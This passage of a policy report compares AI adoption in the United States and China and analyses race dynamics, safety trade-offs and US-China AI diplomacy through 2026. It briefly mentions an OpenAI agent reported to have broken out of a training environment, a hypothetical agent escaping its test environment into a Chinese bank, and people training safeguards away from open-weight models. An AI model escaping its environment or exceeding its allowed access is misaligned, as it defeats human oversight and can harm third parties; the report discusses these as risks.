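| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | American businesses | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, November 2025 to January 2026 | American businesses | Use in a business function | 18% of firms; 32% weighted by employment |
| Ramp, September 2026 | More than 85,000 American businesses | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
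| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Adoption rates depend on whether companies are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Suppose one company with 100 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not. Only 10% of the companies use AI, but that company employs 53% of the workers. Both figures are correct, but comparing the unweighted share of American companies with a Chinese survey of big companies would make America look far behind.

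China's main official figure on AI adoption covers only large and medium-sized factories. CNNIC reported that more than 30% of manufacturers "above a designated size", normally 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue, had adopted AI by June 2026. The figure leaves out small workshops, as well as all shops, restaurants and law offices. China has 64.7 million small and medium-sized companies, of which nearly three-quarters are tiny and fewer than one in ten are manufacturers.

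NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that American AI adoption is highest in information, professional services, education and finance, while manufacturing is in the lower half of sectors. The official data from both countries are therefore consistent with China being ahead in factories but behind in the economy as a whole.

CNNIC also cites a much higher figure from the market research company IDC, which found that the share of Chinese industrial firms using large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. A fivefold rise in a year is hard to believe, especially as CNNIC's own figure for larger manufacturers was somewhat above 30% in mid-2026. CNNIC and IDC may define use differently, but the lower figure is safer to rely on.

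CSIS reports the results of two commercial surveys that covered both countries. In July 2024, SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, though the Americans were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it. SAS sells data and AI software, so it benefits when American managers worry about falling behind. In its March 2025 survey, McKinsey found almost no difference, with 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America.

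### How much people use it

The Census survey counts a business as a user whether one clerk asks a chatbot a question every fortnight or the business has rebuilt its customer service around agents. CNNIC's count doesn't separate light use from heavy use either, but its report also gives figures on time spent. In December 2025, people who used AI companies' own apps spent an average of 143 minutes in them, while users of phone makers' built-in assistants spent less than six minutes using those. AI+ has a target for the spread of smart devices and agents, so phones with built-in assistants could help officials meet it even though their owners hardly use the assistants.

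CNNIC's growth figures imply that people in China spent about 800 million hours in AI apps that month. That is about 1% of the time they spent watching short videos, which was around 76 billion hours.

But its share is growing quickly. Use of general AI assistants and office tools more than doubled in the year to mid-2026. Models in China processed over 30 trillion tokens a day in June 2025, more than 300 times as many as a year and a half earlier. Token volume is a better sign of how heavily AI is used than the number of users, because an agent that works for an hour uses far more tokens than a single question does.

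Most Chinese use of AI is still fairly light. Three-quarters of users ask it questions, and 11% use it for coding. About a third, or around 14% of the population in December 2025, use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Students are the largest group of users, at 30%, and factory workers make up just over 1%.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a November 2025 US survey used generative AI for work. That question is much broader than CNNIC's category of summaries and slides, and the two surveys cover different populations, so the real gap must be smaller than the one between 14% and 41%. The figures still suggest that Americans use generative AI more at work. McKinsey's survey points to near equality, but it asked people in business, who may be less typical of the population in China than in America.

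American use can be shallow too. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

### Robots and vehicles

China's lead is largest in factory robots. According to CSIS, it had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. That is more than five times as many, but China has about four times as many people, so it has only about a quarter more robots per person. Many factory robots weld or lift in a fixed sequence and need no modern AI, so the figures don't measure how far AI has spread. They do show that Chinese manufacturers are willing to automate, which should help when smarter robots arrive.

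Humanoid robots are closer to what AI+ is meant to encourage. Chinese companies offered more than 400 models in the first half of 2026, and CNNIC expected them to make more than 100,000 robots over the year. These figures measure supply, not how many of the robots do useful work rather than perform at trade fairs.

Baidu's robotaxis had completed more than 17 million rides by November 2025. That total, accumulated over several years, is less than 2% of the 963 million rides Chinese passengers ordered through ride-hailing services in December 2025. Kong and Li add that it is still difficult to cover the cost of each ride. Chinese robotaxis have reached city centres and airports, but they are still a small part of transport, and Waymo and Tesla are strong American rivals.

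### Ding's diffusion deficit

Ding told the Senate in 2023 that China was much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. He measured the difference by dividing the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, an annual ranking from a United Nations agency, into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's best universities and the research spending of its largest companies. The diffusion group included links between businesses and universities. China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion. The United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9.

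By this measure America had a diffusion deficit too, but a smaller one. The result depends on how Ding sorted the indicators, and none of them measured the use of AI. Ding also had more direct evidence, most of it now five to nine years old:

| Indicator | Ding's evidence | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to and use of digital technology | China 83rd in the world in 2017, 67 places behind the United States | 80% of people in China were online by December 2025, up from 73% four years earlier |
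| Cloud computing | More than 85% of American firms used it in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate | CSIS still describes Chinese adoption as relatively low |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | 29 in China and 159 in the United States in 2020–21 | 38% of Chinese students in higher education take a degree or some courses related to AI |
| Industrial robots | Chinese businesses slow to adopt them, according to reports from 2019 and 2020 | More than five times as many in operation as in the United States in 2024 |

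The evidence on robots no longer supports Ding. Education appears to have improved, but the newer figure counts students taking courses and doesn't measure teaching quality, Ding's main concern. Employers still can't find enough AI workers. CNNIC cites a shortage of more than 5 million, with about ten openings for every candidate. The labour ministry's estimate was also 5 million when Ding wrote the essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* after the testimony.

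Cloud computing is the strongest part of Ding's case today. A firm that uses the cloud can rent a model and let the provider keep it up to date. In his essay, Ding blames Chinese policy for some of China's delay in adopting the cloud, because censorship and rules on keeping data in China make foreign services hard to use, and large state companies worry about the security of their data. CSIS agrees that low cloud adoption makes it harder to upgrade AI systems and spread them across the economy. It adds that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure market.

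Chinese firms can avoid the cloud by running open-weight models on their own machines, so Ding's figures are a poorer guide to AI use than they were in 2018. But Kong and Li note that such systems are hard to maintain when firms' equipment and skills vary so much, so a factory that installs a model in 2026 may still be running it unchanged several years later.

CSIS also ranks the United States ahead in broadband and fibre subscriptions, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese data. China's three main telecoms companies had 691 million fixed broadband accounts at the end of 2025, and fibre made up almost 97% of the country's broadband connection points. If Chinese businesses are slow to use the cloud, poor connections are probably not the main reason.

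Ding also pointed to small firms, citing a 2020 report that found fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started using data-based predictions to improve their work. None of the newer figures covers these companies properly. China's deficit has clearly narrowed among consumers and in large factories, but there is no good evidence that it has closed anywhere else.

### Singer's forecast a year later

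In September 2025, Singer expected AI+ to fall short because venture funding for Chinese AI companies had collapsed and because AI needs long development inside each workplace before it becomes reliable.

Both points came from a comparison with Internet+. When that campaign began, China was adding an average of 238 venture funds a year. Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Mobile payments and food delivery apps already worked, so companies mostly needed money to attract customers and build delivery networks. Singer argued that a hospital can't just install ChatGPT, because fitting AI into medical routines, regulations and existing computer systems takes months or years, and few investors were willing to wait that long. Singer didn't expect the government to fill the gap, because growth was slowing and local governments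 were deep in debt.

The forecast about funding has held up poorly. CNNIC counted 1,534 disclosed AI deals in 2025, worth about 153 billion yuan, two-thirds more than in 2024. In the first half of 2026, deals were worth about 250 billion yuan ($37 billion). CNNIC may include types of investment that Singer's source left out, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, but money is clearly less scarce than it seemed in mid-2025.

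However, little of it went to the slow work that Singer described. In 2025, robots attracted 38% of the money, while the use of AI in traditional industries attracted 15%, or about 24 billion yuan. More than three-quarters of all the investment went to Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, rather than to provinces such as Gansu, where a county hospital might need two years of help with its patient records.

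The workplace evidence fits Singer's second point better. According to CNNIC, 33% of industrial applications of large models are in research and design, 32% in management and 24% in production. Models seem to be reaching factory offices before production lines. Chinese companies also told Leiphone, a technology news site that Ding quotes, about problems that take time to solve. General models did badly at specialised industrial tasks, adapting them cost a lot, and buyers had no good way to compare them.

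Most executives in the four Western countries also saw no effect on productivity after three years, so this kind of delay is not peculiar to China. Slow change in workplaces is a reason to expect AI+ to miss its more ambitious goals for 2030, but it doesn't mean China will fall behind the United States.

### Whether campaigns work

Kong and Li argue that state campaigns speed up adoption. City governments that run pilot projects can offer a company roads, data and large numbers of users all at once. Large firms in cars, telecoms and energy draw in smaller suppliers. The state is also a big customer, and Chinese officials are more willing than most to try new technology in real streets and hospitals. In Shenzhen, the government uses AI for 240 kinds of task, from editing official documents to passing residents' complaints to the right office. Officials say AI has cut the time it takes to check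 documents by 90%. That figure comes from state media, but the programme is an example of how quickly a Chinese city can act.

Rural internet access is better evidence, because its results have had time to appear. Beijing began a programme in 2015 to bring networks to the countryside, and it has since supported fibre in more than 130,000 villages. Over ten years, the share of rural people online rose by 37 percentage points, to nearly 70%. Cheap smartphones also helped. Expanding internet access was easier than carrying out AI+, because a telecoms company can connect a village without changing how anyone there works.

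Critics expect AI+ to produce a lot of adoption on paper because officials have to show progress towards loosely defined goals. Arcesati regards the 70% and 90% goals as signals to officials and companies. She notes that local governments short of money are joining in anyway, and that many state agencies and state-owned companies are too rigid to use AI well. Beijing is aware of the problem, and in May 2025 it issued revised rules against waste, requiring officials to prevent vanity projects in online government services. Jiangsu province has banned governments below county level from developing their own service apps.

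Subsidies can also attract more companies than a market can support. CSIS gives the example of electric cars, where fierce competition for local government support helped cut total profits by 33% between 2017 and 2024. It adds that about a third of subsidised industries get support for only one year, which may be less time than a hospital needs to get an AI system working.

The timing of China's growth in generative AI use is a reason to doubt that AI+ has made much difference to ordinary users. The share of people using generative AI rose by almost 19 percentage points in the first half of 2025, after DeepSeek's breakthrough but before the State Council issued the AI+ Opinions in August. It rose by only six points in the second half. Free and capable chatbots probably did more to increase use than any directive, although AI+ had been a slogan since 2024 and could have had some effect before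 August.

American firms have had no comparable campaign, and their use of AI rose by about two-fifths between November 2025 and October 2026. Their forecasts were also fairly accurate. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. To show that AI+ works, its supporters would need evidence that it has reached firms that would not have adopted AI anyway, such as small manufacturers in poor provinces. Arcesati suggests judging the results by output per worker in each industry, since the number of robots installed can rise without productivity gains.

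### If AI+ succeeds

Singer has since warned, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* (Singer), that if AI+ succeeds in spreading AI quickly, the technology could destroy jobs faster than the government can deal with the consequences. He still thinks the campaign could fail for lack of money, or because local governments all back the same kinds of company and waste what they have.

He is most worried about graduates. Young Chinese and their families put years of work into the gaokao, the university entrance exam, because it offers a fairly reliable route to a good job. Someone who starts a degree at 18 could find their intended profession transformed by 22. Youth unemployment was already above 17% in September 2025, and large numbers of unemployed graduates would be a political as well as an economic problem for the Communist Party. Officials have begun to study the risk. Experts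 working with a national standards body have discussed falling demand for labour, and the planning agency is rumoured to be commissioning a large study of AI and jobs.

Singer offers this as a scenario and accepts that AI could also create many new kinds of office work. There is little sign yet that AI+ is causing large-scale unemployment, but the possibility could slow the campaign well before any unrest. Local officials are under pressure to raise the use of AI, but they also have to keep people in work. The easiest way to do both is to install AI without changing anyone's job, which would count as adoption but bring few of the productivity gains that Ding associates with diffusion.

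## What the two strategies imply for an AI race

If China only wants to spread AI through its economy, the United States has less reason to hurry. But American haste also affects what China does. Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to move faster and take more risk because each fears falling behind. That fear alone can lead two countries into a race even if neither wanted one.

### A game of racing or holding back

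Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards AGI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, they have time to test what they build, and each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. People disagree most about what a country gains by racing alone, so the table gives two versions:

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
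|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a country gets 4 from racing alone, racing is its better choice whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

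If racing alone yields only 2, the best choice depends on what the rival will do. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back yields 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p, while racing yields 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above one half. Graylin compared the contest to this kind of game, which is called a stag hunt.

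The same calculation works for other payoffs. If racing alone pays V, and V is less than 3, a country should hold back when p is above 1/(4 − V):

| Payoff for racing alone | Hold back if the chance that the rival does so is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 3 or more | No chance is high enough |

Much of the argument over AI policy is about how large V is. People who think the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage put V high, while those who expect rivals to copy any breakthrough within months, or the winner to lose control of what it has built, put it low. Evidence about China's aims matters only to people who put V below 3.

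A wrong belief can start a race even when V is low. Suppose racing alone is worth 2, both countries would rather hold back together, and American officials misread Chinese policy and put the chance of Chinese restraint at 40%. By their estimate, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing is worth 1.4, so they race. Chinese officials notice and race too, because holding back alone would get them 0 and racing gets them 1. Each country ends up with 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had held back, and China's response looks like proof that the Americans were right. Had American officials put the chance at 60%, they would have held back. An official might easily move from one estimate to the other, since analysts disagree even on how to translate China's term for AGI.

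Real governments also choose more than once. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 to a country, but each country holds back until it sees the other race, and then races for good. Restraint can last if both think the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If a country could race unnoticed for two rounds, the chance would have to be at least 58%. This is why inspections matter so much in arms control. But if the winner of one round can end the contest, there is no later round in which to punish it.

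### How a lead and hostility affect safety

In the simple game, a country either races or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more detailed model in which teams also choose their level of precaution. Precautions make catastrophe less likely but slow a team down. Each team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's level of precaution is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, its AI is safe with probability s.

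The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much each team minds the other winning. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 in a catastrophe. When e is 1, a safe win by its rival is as bad for a team as a catastrophe.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d and takes precautions of s. The follower can overtake only by taking precautions of slightly less than s − d, which would also be roughly its payoff. If it stays behind, its payoff is s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d/e. So the leader can take precautions of up to d/e without giving the follower a reason to reduce its own.

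With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI is safe at most 20% of the time. Doubling the lead raises this maximum to 40%, which supports Anthropic's argument that a large lead gives democracies time for safety work. Halving the enmity has the same effect, however, and some policies change both. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the maximum would fall from 40% to 33%. Nobody can measure enmity between governments, so these numbers only illustrate how a policy that widens the lead could make AI less safe.

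Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Teams that know they are nearly tied have a strong reason to skimp on safety. A government that wants to make a race less dangerous may therefore do better to show its rival its safety precautions than its models' capabilities.

### The argument that the race is a fiction

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that American companies have spread a misleading story about China because it benefits them. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, and two others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warns that it could be self-fulfilling. In the game, the American officials who put the chance of Chinese restraint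 at 40% are an example of this.

In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

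President Trump has used the same argument. In May 2026, he postponed an executive order on voluntary reviews of advanced models, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). On June 2, he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

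An argument can be true even if a company benefits from it. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also gave money to think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's fear of losing a race to AGI, so the critique doesn't come from a rival group. But the critique still needs evidence that China isn't racing. Beijing has funded some work on AGI but shown few signs of racing to build it, so the critique is more convincing about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies.

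If the critics are right about China, American companies would still compete with each other, but the argument that the government must let them hurry would fail. A state legislature could require safety tests without fearing that China would reach AGI first as a result, and the federal government could ask American labs to slow down with less risk of falling behind.

Officials have also described AI as a race that America must win when the goal is to win customers rather than to reach AGI first, even though coming second would then be less frightening. Transformer notes that some of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction". David Sacks said winning meant that the world would run on American technology.

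Talk of a race also affects debate in China. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

### Keeping a lead whatever China wants

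People who want America to keep a large lead don't need to believe that China is racing now. A government can change its aims in weeks, but chip factories take years to build. China already has companies that want to build AGI, and they are only months behind. If Beijing gave them most of the country's chips, Americans might not notice until much of their lead was gone.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given another reason for the United States to stay ahead, one unrelated to AGI. He said on November 20 that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. This reason would apply even if Beijing wanted AI only for its factories.

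Neither argument requires American labs to move as fast as they can. A lead depends on the follower's speed as well as the leader's, so Washington could keep its chip controls and let its own labs slow down. A country 12 months ahead could spend six months on safety work and still be in front, but a pause that long could use up a lead of five to eight months.

China may see American insurance as racing, because its officials can't easily tell whether the United States wants a two-year lead for safety work or to use against China. Ferguson thinks China's insecurity is rational, and points out that Anthropic's paper on 2028 described a possible elevenfold American advantage in compute as "a potentially once-in-a-generation opportunity".

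### Sabotage and a crisis over Taiwan

Some people who take AGI seriously think an American rush to build it would be dangerous because China would respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage any country that seemed close to dominating the others through AI. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could eventually attack data centres physically. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and proposes that governments use the threat of sabotage to deter one another. It therefore argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

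Wang's position is notable because he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". He and his co-authors still want the United States to compete with China, for instance by making more chips at home.

In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers V. If racing alone is worth 4 but there is a 50% chance that sabotage will reduce this to 1, its expected value is 2.5. Holding back then makes sense for a country that is more than two-thirds confident its rival will hold back too.

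This works only if the rival notices the dash in time, which would be easier with a single government project than with several companies whose data centres also serve ordinary customers. Much of the evidence that Anthropic's research has sped up is not public, so a rival could miss such a change, or mistake routine work for a dash and attack without good reason.

Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, fears that China could react by moving against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Beijing could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to stop it. Ferguson thinks a crisis is much closer than most experts assume, because the risk of an American cyberattack on China's weaker systems grows the longer Xi waits.

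China's behaviour since Ferguson wrote this in June gives some reason for doubt. If China were desperate enough for computing power to risk a war over it, it probably would not have left about 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong. Beijing could become more alarmed if American models pulled further ahead, but for now it seems willing to wait for its own chip industry to develop.

### The case for arms control

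Ferguson proposes a détente, an easing of tension like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. He wants the American and Chinese governments to use their joint control of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading, much as nuclear powers tried to do with nuclear weapons. He also wants American companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

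The Soviet precedent is a problem for this proposal. Ferguson notes that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic weapons. He thinks China should want to talk sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But China could also decide to catch up before negotiating, as the Soviets did, and its efforts to build its own chips would suit that plan.

An agreement to stop the spread of Mythos-level models would have to come soon. Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that open models, foreign programs and others beyond its control would match Mythos within six to 18 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. Inspectors would also find copies of a model harder to count than missiles, so controls on AI would probably have to focus on large data centres and on models that companies have not yet released.

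### Whether competing over diffusion is safer

A contest to use AI well should create less pressure than a contest to build AGI first. A Chinese hospital that diagnoses patients faster doesn't make an American hospital worse, and a country that is slow to adopt AI can learn from the other's mistakes, so coming second does much less harm. Suppose a country that holds back while its rival races scores 1.5 points instead of 0, and a country that races alone still scores 2. Holding back is then the better choice whatever the rival does. It scores 3 rather than 2 if the rival also holds back, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the rival races.

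The contest to spread AI and the contest to lead at the frontier are connected. Customers who pay for AI agents help finance the next model, and the data centres that serve those customers can also support research. VandeHei argues that if China caught up in capability and chips, its power supply, robots and cheap models would let it put advanced AI to work faster than the United States could. An American who accepts this might see AI+ as preparation for a race, even if Beijing means it as economic policy.

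Competition to spread AI also creates pressure to install it too early. Chinese officials have targets to meet, and American managers worry about falling behind competitors. A flawed chatbot in one clinic harms a few patients, but if thousands of clinics install it within a year, they will all give the same bad advice.

This kind of haste is most dangerous in the armed forces. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" fighting force. According to Ferguson, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which makes military software, wants the forces to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. That would leave far less time for testing than the military now spends on its most sensitive systems. Ferguson thinks press reports exaggerated how much AI contributed to the American campaign against Iran, but he expects the reports to frighten America's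 adversaries anyway, which could lead those countries to put AI into their own weapons sooner.

Dependence on AI builds up more slowly. Once a city has rebuilt its services around AI and laid off the staff who used to run them, it can't easily switch the system off when something goes wrong. Officials would have a strong reason to keep using a model they no longer trusted. A country that adopts AI widely could find it harder to stop using it than one with only a few powerful models in laboratories.

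Open-weight models add a risk that no government can undo. Anyone who downloads a copy can try to train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. The risk matters more as Chinese models spread. In September, five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, came from Chinese companies, according to VandeHei.

Today's open models are less worrying than future ones. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at cyberattacks in July, so it gives hackers less help than a leaked Mythos would. Open release might discourage racing, because a company gains less from reaching a new capability first if everyone can download something similar a few months later. But open release also shortens leads, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests that the shorter a developer's lead, the fewer precautions it can take without being overtaken.

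Competing to spread AI through the economy seems safer than competing at the frontier when it comes to the most extreme risks, because it gives both sides less reason to rush towards AI they can't control. But it would probably cause more everyday accidents, and the safety advantage would disappear if leading in AI use came to depend on having better models.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Their second meeting, a three-day summit in Washington in late September, produced two agreements on AI. One set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and the other created a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump and Xi also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough, but thought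 the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's State Council used "AI" throughout its own version, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. The disagreement over the name is minor. More seriously, the governments did not define what counts as an incident or what they would tell each other about one, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

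If an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and got into a Chinese bank, a quick message could persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not an attack. A channel for such messages could prevent a crisis without limiting what either country builds.

Washington has tried to limit the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

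Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda on November 10. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This could matter more than the incident channel, because governments using similar tests would find it easier to agree on which models are dangerous. Officials can share a test without revealing their own models' results, which should avoid some of the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in knowing a rival's capabilities.

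Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When a reporter asked what this meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper article based on Reuters. Even so, his position had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add any new guardrails.

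The most specific result was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed on something similar for the use of nuclear weapons. It isn't clear how much the new agreement covers. In the interview AsiaOne reports, Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military" actions and operations. The first wording would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Either would be very hard to check from outside, since a drone with a human operator can look the same as one without.

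None of this has ended the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

### What limits on capability would need from China

The most ambitious recent proposal to slow the race came from a company, OpenAI. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while continuing to build smarter AI. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

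In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that careful labs would fall behind without common rules. In September, when one of its agents broke out of a training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says had "a real competitive cost". OpenAI's Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

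OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight scores 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" a week earlier, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). He also warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027.

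Chinese and American labs could compare perplexity only if they tested their models on the same text and adjusted for differences in how the models split it into tokens. The choice of English or Chinese text would favour some models over others. The text would also have to stay secret until the test, or labs could train on it. Someone both governments trusted would have to choose the text and run the tests, including on unreleased models. Labs in both countries would worry about revealing their methods.

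Beijing might find a fixed limit fairly attractive. If the limit were close to today's best American models, American labs would have to stop there while Chinese labs kept advancing towards it. With a gap of about half a year, Chinese labs could catch up before American labs had shown they were ready to pass the limit. That makes the idea hard to accept for an American government that considers its lead the best defence against Chinese models.

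A freeze, in which every lab stopped where it was, would preserve the American lead, and Chinese officials could easily see it as containment. Anthropic has given them grounds for suspicion, because it wanted a long American lead in May and its chief executive was calling for slower development by September. The two positions are consistent if the lead is meant to leave time for safety, but a Chinese official might conclude that the Americans wanted to stop the race while they were winning.

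Some Americans have similar suspicions. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, the head of the American Edge Project, a policy group funded by Meta, said Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, Transformer reports.

China would also have to change its approach to open models. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or tighten its safeguards, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. The lab would therefore struggle to show that a model above the limit was safe. Beijing would probably have to stop Chinese companies from publishing models above the limit, even though it has promised to share AI with the world and the companies rely on open release to win users.

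Both governments would then have to make their companies comply. Beijing can give its companies orders, but it would have little reason to enforce a limit that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted only voluntarily. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI, but Washington has opposed global rules. For now, American companies would have to agree on a limit among themselves, and Chinese companies would be unlikely to join without Beijing's approval.
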